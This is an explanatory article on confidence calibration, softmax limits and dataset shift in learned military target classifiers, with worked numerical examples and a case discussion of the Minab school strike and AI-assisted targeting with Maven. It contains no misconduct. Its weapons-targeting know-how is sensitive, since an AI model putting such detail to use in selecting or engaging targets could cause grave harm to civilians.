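# Uncertainty calibration and novelty detection in learned target classifiers

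## What a target classifier reports, and what happens when it meets something new

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses software to find objects of military interest in sensor data and identify their types. Detection finds the places in an image or signal where an object might be, and classification assigns each object a type, such as tank or truck. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study from CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds tracking, in which the software keeps updating the position of each object it has classified. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts its history of radar ATR in 1978, and for much of that time engineers designed by hand the features used to distinguish vehicles.

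Most current target classifiers learn from examples which features distinguish one type of object from another. A learned classifier is a mathematical function, usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) engineers set by training. It takes sensor data for one object and outputs a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. It does this for every input, including objects unlike anything in its training data. Calibration research examines whether the confidence matches how often the classifier is right, and novelty detection research looks for ways to flag objects outside the types it learned.

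### The sensors

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in nearly all weather. The images look little like photographs. Zhou and colleagues list grainy noise, geometric distortion and complicated scattering among the reasons people find them hard to interpret, and this difficulty is one reason to automate interpretation.

Long-range radars scan large areas and often lack the resources to process a full picture. Instead, they compress the echoes into a high-resolution range profile, a line of numbers that gives the strength of the return at each distance from the radar. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) explain in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* that this compression flattens a two-dimensional pattern of echoes into one dimension, so two different targets can yield similar profiles from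 some directions.

Thermal infrared cameras record mostly heat that objects emit, so they need no light. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes thermal infrared as the main sensor type for tactical ground vehicles, though a distant target may cover only a few pixels. Small strike drones in Ukraine commonly carry cheap video cameras. Synthetic aperture sonar uses sound to make images of the seafloor, in volumes that take people a lot of work to inspect.

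### How training fixes the list of known classes

The training procedure is much the same for all these sensors. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, write the network as y = f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the sonar image, y the label and θ the parameters. Engineers collect images and attach the true label to each. The training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the true label, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over the data, the engineers freeze the parameters and deploy the network.

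People must choose a classifier's possible labels in advance. These labels are the known classes, and they vary widely in number and specificity. Moore and colleagues use two sonar classes, target and non-target. Brient and colleagues use ten military vehicle types from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images, and in a separate experiment they treat each of 100 individual ships as a class. Safdar and colleagues train on four vehicles from a US Army collection of infrared video. The full collection, according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), dates from 2006 and covers a T72 tank, several armoured personnel carriers and scout vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a pickup, a sport utility vehicle and people on foot.

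Fielded products also have lists of target types. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap that adds automatic target detection to almost any strike drone. The types it can identify include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. Neither this list nor the Army collection includes ambulances.

Adding a class to a classifier takes new training data. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies aircraft and missiles by their sound. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone or weapon appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to gather enough recordings for training, and then updates the software on its stations remotely. Until the update, the software has no class for the new weapon.

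### From logits to confidence

In an invented example, a sensor detects an armoured personnel carrier that an army has converted into an ambulance. The sensor's classifier has four known classes: tank, armoured personnel carrier, truck and missile launcher. The numbers that follow are also invented.

Most classifiers share the layout that Brient and colleagues describe. The early layers reduce the sensor data to a compact set of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into one raw score, called a logit, for each known class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a closer match to that class on the features the network has learned. For the converted ambulance, the logits are 2.0 for tank, 5.0 for personnel carrier, 0.5 for truck and 1.0 for launcher.

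Logits are awkward to read, so a formula called softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) gives it in the standard form, where a<sub>k</sub> is the logit of class k and K is the number of known classes:

$$y_k = \frac{\exp(a_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(a_i)}$$

In words: raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total.

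| Known class | Logit | e to that power | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.046 |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.927 |
| Truck | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.010 |
| Missile launcher | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.017 |
| Total | | 160.2 | 1.000 |

The classifier reports the class with the largest softmax value and gives that value as the confidence, here "armoured personnel carrier, 0.93". Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a lead of three points over the tank's logit becomes a ratio of about twenty to one in the softmax values.

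### Why the classifier cannot answer "none of these"

Softmax divides a total of exactly one among the known classes, so with four classes the largest share is always at least 0.25, however strange the input. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on recognising types of radio signal, states that this makes sense only if the classes together cover every possibility. A classifier trained on four vehicle types does not meet that condition on a battlefield, where other kinds of vehicle are also present.

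Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might have helped. Subtracting 8 from each of the ambulance's logits gives −6.0, −3.0, −7.5 and −7.0. Every class now matches badly, yet the softmax values stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, also point out that a class's softmax value can rise just because another class's score fell. If the tank logit drops from 2.0 to 0, the confidence in "personnel carrier" rises from 0.93 to 0.97, although the object looks no more like a personnel carrier.

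Some designs, such as the one in *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021), replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so all the outputs can be low at once. These outputs are usually computed with the sigmoid function, which turns a logit of −3.0 into about 0.05, so the ambulance with the lowered logits would not match any class. But the sigmoid turns the original logit of 5.0 into 0.99, so the classifier can answer "none of these" only when the logits are low enough.

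*Recognition Awareness* offers a cleaner way to read the softmax figure, as the probability of a class on the assumption that the input belongs to one of the known classes. The full probability then needs another factor:

$$P(\text{carrier} \mid x) = P(\text{carrier} \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

Softmax gives, at best, the first factor on the right-hand side of the equation. It does not give P(known | x), the probability that the object is of a known kind. For the ambulance, that probability and the product should both be close to zero, but the operator's screen still shows 0.93.

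One remedy is to add a fifth class called "other". The infrared dataset FLIR ATR, which *FDCT* (2025) uses, for example, has six named vehicles and a seventh class labelled "UNKNOWN". The non-target label in sonar serves a similar purpose. Bendale and Boult accept that engineers can train an "other" class on uninteresting objects they have examples of, but no training set can hold every possible unknown object. If the engineers fill "other" with buses and farm tractors, the classifier may well still label the ambulance a personnel carrier, because it has a personnel carrier's hull.

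A conventional network learns only features that tell the known classes apart, according to *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), a paper on recognising individual radio transmitters. A red cross on the side of a vehicle does not help to separate tanks from trucks, so training does not push the network to represent it, even where the sensor could pick it up. According to the same paper, the network may assign an object from an unseen class to one known class with high confidence, or it may give every class a low value.

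Rejecting every object whose output value falls below a threshold does not reliably catch unknown objects. Bendale and Boult tested networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produced low values. One network labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark. Thresholds on softmax values helped somewhat, but Bendale and Boult called the method a relatively weak tool. Those networks are more than ten years old, but *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) still starts from the observation that deep networks confidently place unknown classes among the known ones.

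### Who receives the output

Sometimes a person reads the classifier's output. According to Gray (2023), in *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase*, a set of slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, fire-control platforms have excellent sensors and minutes or more to work with, while munitions have cheap sensors, little computing power and seconds to minutes. A person at a fire-control station could look at the ambulance again or ask for another sensor. But as the U.S. Army's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) describes, that person may not be able to tell why the system labelled an object a tank rather than a civilian vehicle, or how far to rely on the label.

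On a munition, the classifier's output may go to other software. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It separates semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous ones, which select and engage targets without further intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly select and engage targets on its own. In a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Pentagon official denied that the department's AI selects or strikes targets on its own. But the report also describes revised US doctrine in which AI is expected to initiate actions while humans monitor.

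### Three questions about one figure

A report of "armoured personnel carrier, 0.93" leaves the recipient with three questions, and the answers can come apart.

A label is right or wrong for one object. The ambulance's label is wrong, and none of the four labels on the list would have been right.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence figures match how often its labels are correct. For example, out of 1,000 objects reported at 0.93, about 930 should carry the correct label. Calibration describes many reports together, so one mistake does not disprove it, since even a calibrated classifier would mislabel about 70 of those 1,000 objects.

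The system needs a separate novelty score to judge whether an object is of a known kind, because the label and the confidence were not designed for this. It compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input as new.

Suppose the classifier's reports at 0.93 confidence were correct 93 percent of the time in trials that contained only tanks, personnel carriers, trucks and launchers. In the field, it reports 1,000 of these familiar vehicles at 0.93, and it also labels 200 converted ambulances as personnel carriers at 0.93. Now 930 of the 1,200 reports are correct, or 77.5 percent, although the network and its accuracy on familiar vehicles have not changed. The recipient also cannot treat a low figure as a sign of novelty, because a truck half hidden behind a wall may come out at 0.40 even though the trials included trucks.

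## Calibration: when 90 percent confidence means right 90 percent of the time

Calibration has an exact definition. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A calibrated classifier's confidence must match its accuracy at every level of confidence, not just overall. The probability refers to the particular mix of objects that the test data came from. Guo and colleagues add that no real classifier meets this condition exactly, and that no finite test could confirm it because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two objects get exactly the same value.

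A stricter version of calibration covers all the softmax values, not just the largest. For example, among objects for which the classifier gives "tank" a value of 0.30, 30 percent should be tanks, even though the reported label may be "truck". Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, prefer the weaker condition because it is more practical, and most published figures refer to it.

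### Measuring the gap

To check calibration, a tester needs labeled objects that the classifier did not train on. The tester sorts them into bins by the classifier's confidence, such as 0.60 to 0.70 and 0.70 to 0.80, and computes the average confidence and the share classified correctly in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. The points fall along the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated, below it if the classifier is overconfident, and above it if the classifier is underconfident.

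In a hypothetical test on 1,000 vehicles, a classifier reports a confidence of 0.95 for 600 of them and labels 540 of those correctly, an accuracy of 0.90. It reports 0.70 for the other 400 and labels 260 correctly, an accuracy of 0.65. On a reliability diagram, both points lie 0.05 below the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many vehicles each point represents, a limitation that Guo and colleagues also mention.

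The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the objects:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of test objects, M is the number of bins, |B<sub>m</sub>| is the number of objects in bin m, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. For the 1,000 vehicles, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

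Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite image classifiers, therefore also reports a signed gap, average confidence minus average accuracy. In the invented test this gap is 0.85 − 0.80 = +0.05, so the classifier is overconfident on average. ECE can also be small when one bin is badly calibrated. If 990 objects are in bins with a gap of 0.01 and ten are in a bin with a gap of 0.50, ECE is only about 0.015. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.50.

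Two older scores need no bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the softmax values and the ideal answer, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, averaged over N objects:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - [y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

The bracket equals 1 when k is the true class of object i and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the softmax value of the true class:

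$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Suppose a real personnel carrier produces the same logits as the converted ambulance, and therefore a softmax value of 0.93 for "personnel carrier". The prediction has a Brier score of 0.008 and an NLL of 0.08. If a tank produced the same logits, the scores would be 1.77 and 3.08. Neither score can be computed for the ambulance, because the classifier has no output for its true class. The ambulance's predicted label still counts as an error in ECE if the test set includes converted ambulances.

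Both are proper scoring rules, so a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

### A calibrated classifier can be useless

Suppose that 40 percent of the vehicles in a trial are trucks and 20 percent belong to each of the other three classes. A classifier that ignores its input and always reports "truck, 0.40" is right 40 percent of the time, so its ECE is zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on combining kinds of uncertainty, uses a classifier like this to show that ECE can be perfect when the model cannot tell classes apart. The Brier score does penalize such a classifier. If its full output is the trial's class shares, its average score is 0.72, while a perfect classifier scores 0.

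Real classifiers show a milder form of this. Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into features, on four satellite image datasets. Encoders trained beforehand on satellite or aerial images had an average accuracy of 0.847 and an ECE of 0.034. A baseline that used random, untrained features had nearly the same ECE, 0.039, but an accuracy of only 0.739.

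Accuracy and ECE can mislead even when read together. In the invented test, the classifier was right on 800 of 1,000 vehicles. If an engineer overwrites every confidence with 0.80, accuracy stays the same and ECE falls from 0.05 to zero, but the operator can no longer tell the vehicles that the classifier gets right 90 percent of the time from those it gets right 65 percent of the time. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that many studies report only accuracy and calibration error, which do not show this loss.

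The overwritten figures have lost ranking, the tendency of correct labels to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Ranking can also survive when calibration is lost. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that has the true probabilities and then raises each one to the power of 1,000. A confidence of 0.95 becomes practically zero, a terrible estimate, but the order of the objects is unchanged and a threshold could still separate the doubtful ones. The order is enough for deciding which reports to check first, but an operator who follows a rule such as "act only above 0.90" needs the figure itself to be right.

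Accuracy may matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of models in which one was more accurate and the other better calibrated, and added up the penalties for errors and for declining to answer. The more accurate model had the lower total in every model family they studied unless the classifier declined more than about 70 percent of inputs. They caution that the penalties in real applications may give different results, and the harm of firing on an ambulance is very different from the penalties they modelled.

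### True of averages, not of one object

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles with 0.93 confidence and 930 of the labels are right. It is right on all 500 vehicles that are side-on to the sensor, but on only 430 of the 500 that are head-on, or 86 percent. The confidence is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 vehicles, but it is too low for the side-on group and too high for the head-on group. An operator who can see that a vehicle is head-on should trust its label less than the reported confidence implies.

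Calibration permits this because, as Xia and colleagues note, it is a property of the whole input distribution, not of single samples. The figure applies to the next vehicle only if that vehicle comes from the same mix of objects and conditions as the test, and a change of season, sensor or enemy equipment can alter that mix.

### Temperature scaling

Engineers can often repair calibration after training, without touching the network. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before softmax:

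$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{\exp(a_k/T)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(a_i/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits, which lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The ambulance's logits were 2.0, 5.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 gives 1.0, 2.5, 0.25 and 0.5, and raising e to those powers gives 2.72, 12.18, 1.28 and 1.65, which add up to 17.83. The confidence for personnel carrier is 12.18 / 17.83 = 0.68, down from 0.93.

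| Temperature | Largest logit after division | Confidence in "personnel carrier" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.997 |
| 1 (no change) | 5.0 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| Very large | close to 0 | close to 0.25 |

The order of the classes never changes, so the label and the accuracy stay as they were.

To choose T, the engineers freeze the network and run it on labelled objects that it did not train on. Lehmann and colleagues set aside 400 images per dataset for this. A search program tries values of T and keeps the one with the lowest NLL on those objects. As a simplified example, suppose every object produces the ambulance's logits and is either a personnel carrier or a tank. Moving from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the NLL of each carrier from 0.08 to 0.38 and lowers that of each tank from 3.08 to 1.88, so T = 2 gives a lower average NLL when more than about one object in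 five is a tank. The search takes a fraction of a second, according to Guo and colleagues, and the same T then applies to every later input.

Temperature scaling lowers the ambulance's confidence score from 0.93 to 0.68, which seems more appropriate, but it uses no information about ambulances. The engineers chose the temperature using only known classes, and a real personnel carrier with the same logits also drops to 0.68.

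Matrix scaling is a more flexible correction that multiplies the logits by a matrix of adjustable numbers, which for 100 classes means more than 10,000 parameters. On one 100-class task with 5,000 images for fitting, Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling raised ECE from 16.5 to 25.5 percent, while temperature scaling, which has one parameter, lowered it to 1.3 percent.

### What happened to deep networks

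That last comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and is part of the finding that made calibration a busy research topic. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet, a type of network in common use at the time. LeNet had an ECE of 4.9 percent. ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5 percent, because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Across their image and text datasets, ECE was typically between 4 and 10 percent.

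Guo and colleagues attribute overconfidence to training, which minimises negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the training images. Once a large network labels nearly all of those images correctly, it can lower the NLL further only by raising its confidence. The NLL on new images then gets worse, although accuracy may still improve. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the test NLL rose. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration got worse with deeper and wider networks, with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They do not claim that any of these is the cause.

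In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families and found that accurate networks are not always overconfident, although many papers had assumed they were. Several recent families, including the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining, or earlier training on a bigger general dataset, hardly affected calibration. For one model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images.

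Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newest models they tested were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a pretrained network with 86.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for a less accurate Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling cut these to 0.016 and 0.021. A classifier's ECE before scaling is therefore a poor guide to its calibration afterward, and a developer who assumes that deep networks are overconfident may lower confidence that is already too low. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence can be useful where caution is valuable, but it may also lead users to set aside correct labels.

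Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, including on data like the training data. This seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, but they tested on ImageNet itself, where even the least pretrained model had more than a million relevant images. Pretraining may matter more where labelled data are scarce, as they usually are for military sensors.

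The type of network that is best calibrated on photographs may not be the best on other images either. On four medical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers of either generation. Temperature scaling also helped much less on three of the four datasets than it had on photographs. Radar and sonar images differ from web photographs at least as much as ultrasound scans do, so a developer cannot rely on calibration results from ImageNet and has to measure calibration again on radar or sonar data.

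### Label smoothing

Another approach changes the training itself. In ordinary training the target for a tank image is 1 for "tank" and 0 for everything else, which a network can approach only with ever larger differences between logits. Label smoothing softens the target by mixing in a small equal share for each class:

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

With four classes and λ = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target for a tank image to 0.925 for "tank" and 0.025 for each of the other classes. This discourages extreme confidence and often improves accuracy, so many standard training recipes include label smoothing.

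Xia and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the amount of label smoothing and found that more smoothing made confidence worse at separating correct labels from wrong ones. If the user tolerated only 1 percent errors on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could answer almost no inputs. This happens because smoothing pushes the largest logit down harder when the label is probably right than when it is probably wrong, so errors keep relatively high confidence. A correction to the logits after training recovered most of the lost ability to separate right from wrong labels. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, once engineers recalibrate after training, no special training method consistently beat the ordinary one. For a target classifier, then, label smoothing looks like a poor choice unless the classifier needs it for accuracy.

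### How far to trust an ECE figure

Published ECE values depend on choices that readers cannot see from the number alone. The first is how the confidence scores are binned. Suppose a classifier reports 100 objects at 0.91 and gets 96 right, and reports another 100 at 0.99 and gets 94 right. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the groups fall in different bins and ECE is 0.05. Errors that cancel inside a bin always make the estimate too low.

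Small samples inflate the measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has ten test objects in a bin at 0.90, exactly nine will be right only about 39 percent of the time, and the measured gap between confidence and accuracy will average 0.07. With 1,000 objects in the bin, the average gap drops below 0.01. A trial with a few hundred vehicles spread over 15 bins can therefore show a noticeable calibration error even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

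Minderer and colleagues show that the two effects can change a conclusion. The sampling error is larger for less accurate models and grows with the number of bins. In one family of networks, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending only on the number of bins. Comparing studies is also risky, since Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width and Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each.

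The Brier score and NLL avoid bins, but both improve when a classifier becomes more accurate, so a better score does not show that the confidence figures improved. NLL also becomes infinite if the classifier assigns the true class a probability of exactly zero even once, which some recalibration methods allow. A tester who wants to know whether 0.93 means 93 percent needs a reliability diagram with the number of objects in each bin, and a proper score to detect a classifier that labels every object "truck".

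## How confidence goes wrong when conditions change

A trial result such as "reports at 0.93 are right 93 percent of the time" holds for the vehicles, weather and sensor of that trial. It may not hold on a snow-covered front where the enemy uses different vehicles in different proportions. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a classifier trained on and the data it meets in use. It can begin before deployment, when people choose what goes into the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who collects handwriting and throws out the illegible characters, although people do write illegibly. An engineer who deletes blurred frames from a set of tank images creates the same kind of shift.

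### Four kinds of change

The data a classifier meets have a joint probability, which says how often each input x occurs together with each true label y. It can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of inputs, but not P(y | x), the right label for each input. For example, a personnel carrier under snow or a camouflage net is still a personnel carrier. If a classifier had learned the true P(y | x) for every possible image, covariate shift would not affect its calibration. But real networks learn an approximation, which is usually best where they had the most training data.

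Covariate shift can occur even when the images are ordinary. The trial included hundreds of head-on views, but on a road where every vehicle drives towards the sensor, the reports with 0.93 confidence from the last section are right only 86 percent of the time.

New classes are objects that belong to none of the known classes, like the converted ambulance. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog-and-cat classifier that is shown a fox. They group new classes with concept shift because the relation between input and label changes in both. For a target classifier, it helps to separate the two, because an ambulance may look different enough from the training vehicles for a detector to flag it, while under concept shift the image itself may show no sign of the change.

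The proportion of each class, P(y), can change while the vehicles in each class look the same as before. For example, a trial might include equal numbers of all four vehicle types, while an armoured offensive might consist mostly of tanks.

Under concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. For example, if a classifier labels vehicles as friendly or hostile by their type, and an army starts using captured vehicles, identical images need new labels.

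### Correcting for changed proportions

Of the four changes, this one has an exact correction, provided that someone knows the new proportions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k for a given image is proportional to P(x | k), the chance that a vehicle of that class produces the image, times the share of that class. If vehicles of each class look the same in the field as in the trial, P(x | k) cancels and only the ratio of the two shares remains:

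$$P_{\text{field}}(k \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{trial}}(k \mid x)\,r_k}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_{\text{trial}}(i \mid x)\,r_i}, \qquad r_k = \frac{\text{share of class } k \text{ in the field}}{\text{share of class } k \text{ in the trial}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a vehicle the softmax values from the ambulance example, and that these values were calibrated in a trial with equal shares of each vehicle class. In the field, 60 percent of the vehicles are tanks.

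| Known class | Trial share | Field share | Ratio | Softmax value | Product | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.22 |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.927 | 0.371 | 0.75 |
| Truck | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Missile launcher | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.000 | 0.496 | 1.00 |

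The confidence in "personnel carrier" drops from 0.93 to 0.75, although the image and the network are the same. An operator who still reads 0.93 will overestimate how often such reports are right. A more extreme mix of 80 percent tanks, 15 percent trucks, 3 percent launchers and 2 percent personnel carriers also changes the label, and the corrected answer is "tank, 0.64".

The correction is only as accurate as the shares used to compute it. Nobody has an exact count of the enemy's vehicles during a battle, and the mix on one road can change within a day. If the crew assumes 60 percent tanks but the four types are equally common, the corrected 0.75 is too low. The method also can't correct for ambulances, because their share in the trial was zero and the ratio is therefore undefined.

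### When the picture is old and the answer has changed

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although other counts differ. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the military area by about 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from that database.

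The case illustrates concept shift because the site's correct label had changed but the record had not. Targeting officials relied on satellite images that were about seven years old. A classifier that correctly labelled an image of a military building would give that same image the same label with the same confidence years later, whatever the building had become, because nothing in the image shows that it is out of date. A fresh image could have shown the fence or the painted playground, so the age of the data matters as much as the classifier's confidence.

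Nobody has established that a classifier made an error at Minab. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that the Maven Smart System malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Maven, made by Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources to help staff select targets, among other tasks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, a different task from labelling vehicles in sensor images.

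Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that the targeting platform had alerts to re-verify old records, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials. In October 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its report, and sources told The Straits Times that it planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

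### Why a temperature from the trial does not carry over

Temperature scaling uses nothing of the input except the logits, and engineers choose the temperature on data from familiar conditions.

In the last section's invented test, a classifier reported 0.95 for 600 vehicles and 0.70 for another 400, and its ECE was 0.05. Now the same sensor looks through fog. Suppose the classifier reports the same confidence figures as often as before, but accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.70 in the first group and from 0.65 to 0.50 in the second:

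$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.70 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.50 - 0.70| = 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23$$

The classifier now gets 620 of 1,000 vehicles right instead of 800. The operator still sees 600 reports at 0.95 and 400 at 0.70, so they can't tell from the confidence figures alone that anything has changed.

If the engineers had fitted a temperature after the trial, it would have corrected only the overconfidence measured there. For simplicity, suppose each vehicle has one serious rival class and the other two classes have negligible softmax values. A temperature of 1.35 then lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.90 and one of 0.70 to 0.65, which almost exactly matches the accuracies in the trial. In fog, confidence would still exceed accuracy by 0.20 and 0.15.

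| Temperature | Reported confidence | ECE in the trial | ECE in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 1.35 (fitted on the trial) | 0.90 and 0.65 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| 3.7 (fitted on fog) | 0.69 and 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The last row shows that temperature scaling could correct most of the calibration error if the engineers had labelled examples of vehicles in fog. They rarely have such labels in the field, because someone has to confirm what each vehicle was. A temperature fitted on fog also makes the classifier badly underconfident on clear days, so no single temperature works for both conditions.

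### Early evidence from distorted photographs

The invented case assumes that confidence stays the same while accuracy falls. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether real networks behave this way in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, one of the first large comparisons. They trained networks on clean images from two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each. The correct labels stayed the same, so this was covariate shift.

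Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE for mild distortions, but its ECE rose significantly as the shift increased. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, were better calibrated under the stronger distortions. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks to test whether size alone explained the ensembles' advantage, and the larger networks were no better at medium and strong shifts.

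Temperature scaling can also make predictions worse when the data change. Ovadia and colleagues tested it on 37 million records of online advertisements, where the task was to predict whether a person would click. They imitated a changing market by replacing some of the categories in each record with random ones. Under this shift, the network had a worse Brier score with temperature scaling than without any correction.

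These tests are limited by the age of their networks, since later networks are calibrated differently even on clean photographs. They are also limited by their use of artificial distortions as a convenient substitute for real changes.

### Natural shifts and the cost of caution

Roschewitz and colleagues addressed both limits. They trained 420 models, including classifiers built on recent large pretrained networks, on eight tasks and tested them on data from conditions that had changed for ordinary reasons. In one task, the mammograms came from different scanners. In others, laboratories had stained tissue samples differently, or photographs came from new locations. Class proportions also changed in four of the eight tasks, so the study measures mixtures of shifts more than covariate shift alone.

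Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most useful step for a single network was adding some unrelated images to the recalibration data. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images. This gave the best calibration under shift across all eight datasets, even when the task was reading medical scans. Plain temperature scaling with the added textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for calibration under shift.

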